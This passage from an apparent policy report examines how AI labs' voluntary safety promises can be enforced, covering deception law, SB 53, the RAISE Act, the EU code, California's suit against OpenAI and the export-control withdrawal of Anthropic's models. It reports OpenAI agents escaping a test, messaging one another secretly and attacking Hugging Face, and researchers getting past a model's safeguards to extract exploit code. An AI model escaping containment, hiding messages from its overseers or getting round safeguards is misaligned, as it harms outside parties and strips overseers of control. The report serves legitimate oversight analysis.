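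The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement on this reasoning. No general federal law required most businesses to have a privacy policy, but the FTC treated a company that published one and then ignored it as having deceived its customers. A weakness of section 5 is that the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and can then seek a fine if the company violates it. This is why Facebook, which accepted an FTC order over broken privacy promises in 2012, paid a penalty only in 2019, when it paid $5 billion for violating that order. State laws often allow penalties for a first deception.

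This framework is hard to apply to a testing promise. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally, but later acknowledged that the tools that monitor its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". To win a deception case, a regulator would need to find a specific statement that this gap made false. A general remark that monitoring is important would not be enough, because it remains true even if the company fails to monitor.

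Materiality is another obstacle. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to draft emails may not care how OpenAI contains a research model that no customer will use. The people most affected by a containment failure are outsiders, who may have bought nothing from the company. A regulator could answer that businesses care whether a supplier's experiments might lead to attacks on their own systems, particularly if they give that supplier access to their data. That argument has been less abstract and much easier to make since July 2026.

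#### The states' cases against OpenAI

The FTC has sued companies over exaggerated claims about AI products. One was Evolv, which sold AI-based weapons scanners to schools. States have brought the main cases about a frontier developer's safety claims. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns.

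The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Much of their evidence concerns children, suicide and dangerous medical advice, but they also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. They use this voluntary promise to argue that the company's appearance of caution was false.

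A victory for the states would not necessarily mean that breaking the pledge was itself unlawful. They cite the broken pledge as one of many alleged signs of a false image, along with the age rating OpenAI claimed for its app, and a court could rule for them without giving the pledge much weight. Iowa has gone further, with a separate claim about how OpenAI tests agents. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

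Deception law also discourages companies from making specific safety promises, because a company that promises nothing about safety has no promise to break. If courts punish companies for detailed assurances that prove false, company lawyers will ask for vaguer ones. Letting companies freely publish false assurances would be worse, however, because customers could not then trust the accurate ones.

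#### Promises to investors

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must show that a company knowingly or recklessly misstated something material, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The obvious example would be a company that falsely claims to have completed outside tests and whose share price falls when the truth comes out. Courts usually dismiss broad statements such as "safety is our priority" as puffery, on the theory that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

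The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company can be liable for a material false statement in its registration document even if the mistake was innocent. The usual legal protection for forecasts also does not cover an initial public offering. Anthropic has filed such a registration document. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes from the version filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite.

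Such a stark warning makes it hard for investors to claim later that they weren't told of the danger. But it does not excuse a false statement about what the company is already doing. Some courts have also found it misleading to warn that a problem might occur when it already had. A developer would be taking a serious legal risk if it warned investors that its agents could escape a test while knowing that some already had.

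### Statutes built on a company's own policy

Three statutes now require developers to write down how they will manage severe risks, and each gives an official some power to act afterward. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that December, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The third is the EU AI Act, which has a voluntary code of practice.

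| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the code do so through a framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
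| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | AI Office able to enforce since 2 August 2026, with an extra year for older models |

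#### SB 53

The central duties in SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

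SB 53 turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty without dictating most of its content. For example, the company has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it does not have to use any. If it promises in its framework to have every new model tested by an independent group, it has to keep that promise. It can revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

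This gives companies a reason to promise less, and OpenAI may already have responded to it. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework for the purpose of complying with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older policy on severe risks, which remained in effect. The group found several differences:

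- The older policy calls for stopping further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. The newer one does not.
- The older policy commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of its safeguards. Under the newer one, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older policy covers internal deployment, while the newer one applies largely to models that outsiders use.

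Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, and a company could have an innocent reason for keeping a legal document short. The effect is still significant, because OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it fails to follow the newer framework, while its stronger promises remain in a document it did not write for that statute. A narrow framework has its own risks, since SB 53 requires the company to address internal use. Legislators could reduce the incentive to write narrow frameworks by setting a minimum for each subject, but they would then be writing safety standards themselves, which SB 53 avoids.

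It is uncertain whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable under SB 53. An ordinary loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A company must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The category most likely to apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

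OpenAI's agents secretly exchanged messages during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception, so a regulator could argue that the incident qualified. OpenAI could reply that stealing data from a website that hosts AI models is far less serious than a catastrophe. If the regulator were right, the 15 days to report it would have run out by 4 August, counting from the day OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders. Because these reports are confidential, the public might not know whether OpenAI had sent one.

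SB 53's penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the law's main duties, and 0.005 percent for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The European maximum for the larger company would be $600 million. California's fines could still add up if a company committed many violations, and an official finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fines.

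#### New York and the European code

The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than SB 53 does. That is tight but realistic for a first notice, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack one day after identifying its agents. The deadline would not have helped in June, because the 72 hours start only when a company determines that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI's staff had not recognised what their alert meant. The Act will also create an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

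The European code differs from both state laws because a company that departs from it does not automatically break the AI Act. However, the Commission considers promises made under the code when setting the size of a fine.

The code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks. That strengthens the case that signatories should report an event like the Hugging Face attack, even though the Act defines a serious incident narrowly. In July, though, reporting would have depended mostly on goodwill, because the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules.

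#### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, a state statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested it might use its regulatory powers against them. Twenty-four attorneys general opposed that idea in a letter announced in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

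An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can pre-empt one, and a court would have to agree that it had. OpenAI evidently took SB 53 seriously enough to write a framework for it in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain still treated the law's penalties as a real threat in September. A company that drops a safety practice because it hopes the law will be pre-empted would be liable for any violations in the meantime unless Congress decided otherwise.

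### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

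The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that allows public officials to have a public nuisance stopped. It does not cite SB 53. Bonta may have judged that the attack fitted poorly with that law's definition of an incident, and the Unfair Competition Law also offers broader remedies.

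The case relies on voluntary promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight, and then failed to follow its own internal policies, including the Preparedness Framework. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that the framework called for.

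Bonta argues that OpenAI's framework described precautions the company was not taking, which would be deceptive even though no law required OpenAI to describe them. He is not asking the court to treat the framework as a contract. If the court agrees with him, a published safety policy will be close to enforceable in California whether or not SB 53 covers it. OpenAI might reply that its framework described goals, or that customers did not choose ChatGPT because of how the company monitors internal tests.

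The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. California has to show that OpenAI's testing substantially and unreasonably interferes with rights that the public shares. Its most striking evidence is OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court could not tell from that number alone how many incidents were dangerous, because an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden internal server is very different from one that attacks another company. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents.

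#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Boone reports that Pusateri also pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

The first point could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry at the time, since Anthropic and Meta models also entered outside systems. It is a weaker answer to the deception claim, because other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring true. The later improvements can't show that OpenAI's assurances were accurate when it gave them, and are relevant mainly to what a court should order now.

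#### What the court could order

California wants an end to the alleged nuisance, any profits OpenAI made from the practices at issue, and an injunction, which is a court order to change how OpenAI operates. The injunction would probably matter most, because OpenAI could not lift it alone. The company's own pause in training its most capable models lasted only from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint.

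The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. A California appeals court upheld a large total in 2022, about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted individual communications as violations under this law and a companion statute.

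The lawsuit could also bring out evidence that METR's voluntary review did not reach, such as how OpenAI handled the early warnings, because a judge can order a party to hand over documents and make witnesses testify under oath. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. California also belongs to a 15-state coalition that has demanded information from OpenAI, but not damages (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

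These remain allegations until a court rules, and the two sides could settle first. A settlement might give California enforceable terms on monitoring and containment, but it would leave open whether the legal theory was sound.

### Plaintiffs other than the state

Attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law without having suffered any injury, so premise three is wrong about them. It is much closer to the truth for everyone else. For example, since 2004, a private plaintiff suing under California's Unfair Competition Law has had to show a loss of money or property.

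Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, are now testing that limit. Days before Bonta sued, they prepared a complaint under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They seek an injunction rather than money. Such a case is possible because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it had to divert staff time and resources to counter an unlawful practice. The defendants will presumably reply that campaigning on AI is these groups' normal work, so they diverted nothing.

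The nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said about the danger. For example, they cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements help show that a company knew about a risk, but they make it harder to argue that the company hid it. The nonprofits' case is therefore stronger as a complaint about dangerous conduct than as one about broken promises.

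A company whose systems an agent has damaged has a simpler route, because it can sue for negligence without relying on a promise. Hugging Face could bring such a claim against OpenAI. OpenAI's published policies could still help Hugging Face's case, because American courts often accept a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though not as proof. A rival that lost sales because a competitor lied about its testing could also sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law.

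The fourth premise fails for similar reasons. A pledge rarely names a penalty, but statutes and general legal remedies can supply one once a plaintiff identifies a duty the company violated. The table lists who could act on each kind of promise.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Possible remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge, such as the July 2023 commitments or the Accord | The FTC or a state attorney general, if the company misled the public | Injunction; civil penalties under many state laws | Vague wording, and doubt that consumers relied on it |
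| CAISI testing agreement | Probably nobody | None publicly known | The 2024 versions were not binding, and the current terms are unpublished |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | California's attorney general | An order from the San Francisco court | Its safety terms govern who decides, not which tests a model must pass |
| A framework published under SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The company writes the framework and can narrow it |
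| A framework published under the RAISE Act | New York's attorney general, from 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in effect |
| The European code | The AI Office, through the AI Act | Corrective measures and fines of up to 3 percent of turnover | A company may comply with the Act by other means |
| Statements to investors about testing | Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages or civil penalties | Courts dismiss general assurances as puffery |
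| Public assurances about monitoring and containment | California's attorney general, in the current suit | Injunction, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation | No court has yet ruled on the theory |

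## Government pressure behind voluntary agreements

Probably nobody could sue a developer for breaking a CAISI testing agreement, but the US government has other ways to influence developers. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take its two newest models off the market within hours. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request. Critics concluded that companies now need official permission to release a frontier model, even though Order 14409 disclaims any such requirement.

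### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had been cooperating with the government long before the dispute. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes nearly two years of joint work on testing, which became closer that spring while officials developed the approach behind Order 14409. Before Fable 5 launched, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for ways around the model's safeguards. The government also received a preview of the model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

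Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

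Researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns to the White House.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complained in its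 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally.

The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that Act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

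Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It tested older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check its claim more easily than the government's unpublished concern.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily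 strong". If so, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had treated as inadequate.

### What Anthropic agreed to in return

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that when the remaining controls ended, Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models.

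Anthropic's own list has more detail:

- The government would get expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. It could test both the models and their safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- Anthropic would promptly notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- The company would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
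- It would work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

This is more than the July 2023 commitments offered, particularly on access to safeguards. But the promise of early access has no minimum number of days, and the list does not cover what happens if a test goes badly. It also mixes new promises with existing practice, as Anthropic acknowledged, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the 18 days.

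A separate project to create a scale for the severity of a bypass may prove more useful. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A finding would score higher if it gave users abilities beyond those of existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack, or was easy for others to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. Commerce might have disagreed, but the two sides would have been arguing about the same questions. However, as with the Accord's shared standards, companies would be writing the scale used to judge their own failures.

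### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that officials had asked it to start with a limited preview. It also told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

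According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad release. OpenAI made the model generally available the next day. It had delayed the release for 13 days because officials asked it to.

### The de facto licensing argument

Under a licensing system, a company needs official approval before it may sell a product. The argument that the United States now has such a system for frontier models, without a statute that creates one, goes as follows:

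1. Order 14409 is voluntary, and a company may lawfully decline to take part.
2. The government holds other powers that can remove a model from the market within hours.
3. Companies know this and change their release plans to satisfy officials.
4. Participation is therefore not a free choice, and official consent works like a licence.

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that government pressure is behind the voluntary agreements, in the Center for American Progress article and a later essay for Lawfare. HSF Kramer reaches a similar conclusion from a business perspective, advising that declining to participate is risky because of the threat of sudden export controls. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, partly because a company that declines could attract national security scrutiny. Four days before the Anthropic letter, Heath (2026)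 objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

The government does have the power to remove a model, but that power is somewhat narrower than it appeared in June. Commerce barred foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The company has since updated its privacy policy to let it collect information about citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. A developer with a working nationality check could keep serving Americans after a similar letter, although losing every foreign customer and employee would still harm it severely.

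The legality of the power is also untested. Anthropic chose to negotiate. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June over its loss of access, but the controls ended a week later.

OpenAI's delay is good evidence that companies accommodate officials, but weaker evidence of why. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. It very likely did, but it also had ordinary reasons to oblige, since it sells to the government and the delay turned out to be short. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) draws on records from a lawsuit to describe 28 messages that officials sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September, identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore approving recipients before they finished the framework at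 the end of July, and they continued afterwards. Getting a customer list cleared is much like applying for a licence, though it is unclear from the messages what would happen to a company that skipped this step.

Anthropic's experience fits the argument less well than its supporters suggest. The company had shared its models and still lost them, and companies have little reason to cooperate if they face the same threat when they do. Conner writes that the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", but the trigger in June was a reported weakness, and there is no sign that Anthropic had refused a test. Supporters could reply that early sharing gives a company a better chance of hearing about a weakness before launch, and HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may have ended the controls sooner than a lawsuit would have. These benefits would make participation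 prudent but not compulsory.

The GPT-5.6 release is the better example of licensing because OpenAI waited for officials before its general launch. What happened to Fable 5 was closer to a product recall, which governments can also impose on products that need no licence. Lutnick blurred this distinction when he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Together, the two episodes support only the conclusion that officials can delay or stop a release and that companies plan around this power. Nobody has shown that officials can use it to make an unwilling company submit to testing.

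Some of the critics would give the government a similar power by law. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In its statement on the day of the letter, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing. While these critics object mainly to the procedure, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried more about the control itself. He described the action as a step towards politicising AI and centralising power over it.

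### The administration's account

Administration officials have presented the episode as cooperation. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote that the government and the private sector had "worked together in a way we have never seen before". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce assessed "diversion risks", the danger of a product reaching someone who should not have it, before Lutnick decided that suitable safeguards were in place. The restrictions then ended, as officials had told Anthropic during the talks that they would once it addressed their security concerns (Fortune, 2026).

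On this account, the export controls were an emergency response to a dangerous product and had nothing to do with whether a company joined a voluntary framework. The timing supports this, since the framework did not yet exist. The concern also seemed reasonable. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the model's exceptional hacking skills, and officials could fairly treat a narrow bypass as a warning that a wider one might follow. Citing anonymous sources, The Next Web says officials may also have been motivated by fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the bypass.

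The account is less convincing on why Commerce chose to restrict foreigners. It was unclear what Anthropic had changed about foreign access before Fable 5 returned to users around the world, which suggests that nationality was a convenient legal route and the bypass was the real concern. The restriction also hurt people who posed no threat. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, following weeks of negotiation. The ban also covered foreign security staff who were using the model to repair vulnerable systems.

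### Punishing a company and enforcing an agreement

The episode in June showed that the government can seriously harm a developer, but it provided no evidence that the government can make one complete a test. The licensing debate often confuses the power to harm a company with the power to make it keep an agreement.

If a company promises testers 30 days with a model and gives them 10, an official who wants to enforce the promise needs a written term, a way to establish that the company broke it, and an order that gives the testers the other 20 days. An export-control letter provides none of these. It is legally based on a danger to national security, which need not have anything to do with a missed test, and it stops foreigners from using the model without giving the testers more time.

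The government could instead threaten to send the letter if a company breaks its promises. The threat might deter a flagrant refusal to share a model. It would be much less credible for a late report or a test that was four days too short, because few officials would cut off hundreds of millions of users over either. Most broken promises are likely to be minor ones like these.

Courts also limit how far the government can go in punishing a company. In February, the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. On 28 August, a federal judge ruled that the administration's attempts to ban and punish Anthropic, including that label, were unlawful, and called them "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The case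 did not concern testing or export controls. Still, an official who used a security power to settle a dispute over a testing agreement would have to defend the security reasons in court, and the company would argue that they were a pretext.

Export controls have one advantage over promises tied to a public release, because they can affect a model that never leaves the laboratory. The June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a similar letter could disrupt work on an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But it could not require the company to monitor its agents, preserve its logs or let an investigator in, the terms that would have helped most in July.

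Commerce could have imposed specific terms through export licences, because a company that violates the conditions of its licence breaks the law. If Lutnick had kept the licence requirement and granted Anthropic a licence on condition that it give CAISI 30 days with each new model, the government could have enforced that testing period, at least until a court considered whether the export statute allowed the condition. The arrangement could not then have been described as voluntary. Lutnick instead removed the requirement and accepted general commitments. The government can threaten new controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments, but they are so loose that the two sides could easily disagree about whether it has.

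The government's power to punish also does not help a company when the government breaks its side of an agreement. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer would have to complain to people who could take its products off the market. De Mooy's fixed end date would help only if a neutral person could settle disputes about it.

### The lawsuit over the secret framework

The government has not published the framework it finished at the end of July. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal agencies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority the government was relying on. The agencies included the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which AI companies help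 find and repair software flaws.

None of the agencies had produced a record by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington. The group described a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its complaint, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. It asked for an injunction requiring the agencies to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. It argued that new models were passing through the review while investors, independent evaluators and California legislators were making decisions without knowing the rules.

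The parties agreed on a narrower request in mid-September. On 30 October, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding them.

| Withheld record | Length | Date | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and privileged internal communications |
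| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same information-sharing law, and confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. But in August, a White House official defended the decision not to publish by saying that a lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document later, which the rules sometimes allow even after someone has requested it. They would then have to explain how releasing it could gravely damage national security when they had already gone through it with a group of companies. A judge can read the seven-page document in private to decide whether the exemption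 applies.

The information-sharing law also fits the framework poorly. Congress passed it in 2015 to protect cyber-threat information exchanged between companies and the government, whereas the government wrote the framework itself, as a set of terms for companies. The claim of privilege is stronger for the draft order, which includes discussion with government lawyers. But the government identified that draft as the record covering the framework's legal authority, so if the claim succeeds, the public will still not know what that authority is.

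Secrecy makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to check whether anyone has kept the agreement. If OpenAI gave the government a model for eight days, nobody outside the process could tell whether that broke a term, satisfied one or was a favour. Journalists could not ask the company to explain a shortfall, and a state attorney general would have no published promise to compare with its conduct. Outsiders also cannot check how officials behave. Conner imagines an administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the withheld messages would show whether anything like it had.

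Hidden terms also hurt companies, including those that want to comply. Anthropic had to work out what worried the government from verbal descriptions and a report it believed was the basis for the order. A written description of the bypass and a standard for an adequate repair would have let its engineers start on the right problem that evening. Developers outside the process can only infer the rules from what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two cases do not clearly fit the same rules. Anthropic shared its model early and lost it after launch, while OpenAI agreed to a delay and launched 13 days later.

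The government has a better case for withholding the list of trusted partners than for withholding the framework. The labs supplied confidential customer lists, and naming every organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model would show thieves whom to target. A court could protect those names and still order the release of the seven pages that set out the rules.

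## How well companies have kept earlier promises

The promises that companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 are public, unlike the secret framework, and researchers have compared them with what each company later published. Companies mostly kept the promises that required little of them. Several leading developers have since weakened the most demanding one, a promise to pause.

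### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored all sixteen companies that joined the White House commitments, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. A company got a 1 only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately assigned each of the 480 scores. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

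OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45.

| What the company promised | Companies credited, out of 16 |
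|---|---|
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Have outsiders red-team its models | 8 |
| Red-team its models internally | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Publish the results of adversarial tests | 5 |
| Cover all five listed areas of risk when red-teaming | 2 |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 |
| Keep model weights in a secure environment | 4, or 5 with Palantir |
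| Limit access to weights to staff who need it | 3, or 4 with Palantir |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1, or 2 with Palantir |

Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Their average score was 17 percent if the software company Palantir is counted as a zero, or 23 percent if it gets full marks by default because the researchers did not think it built frontier models. Ten of the other fifteen companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

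To get a 1 for internal red-teaming, a company had to distinguish its internal tests from external ones and show that the internal tests covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security. Apple got a 0 because its technical report described both manual and automated red-teaming but did not name the risks its testers looked for. Salesforce had disclosed 19 internal exercises and got a 0 for much the same reason. The rule was hard to apply evenly. Amazon got a 1, although the published justification mentions only that its staff red-teamed models by hand.

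The result for outside testing is probably too favorable. The companies had promised to draw on independent experts for every major release. In the full version of the paper, Wang and colleagues credit at least four of the eight companies for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event held in 2023. Three of those four were Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI. Their flagship models at the cut-off date came out in 2024, so the event cannot have tested those models.

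### What the score measures

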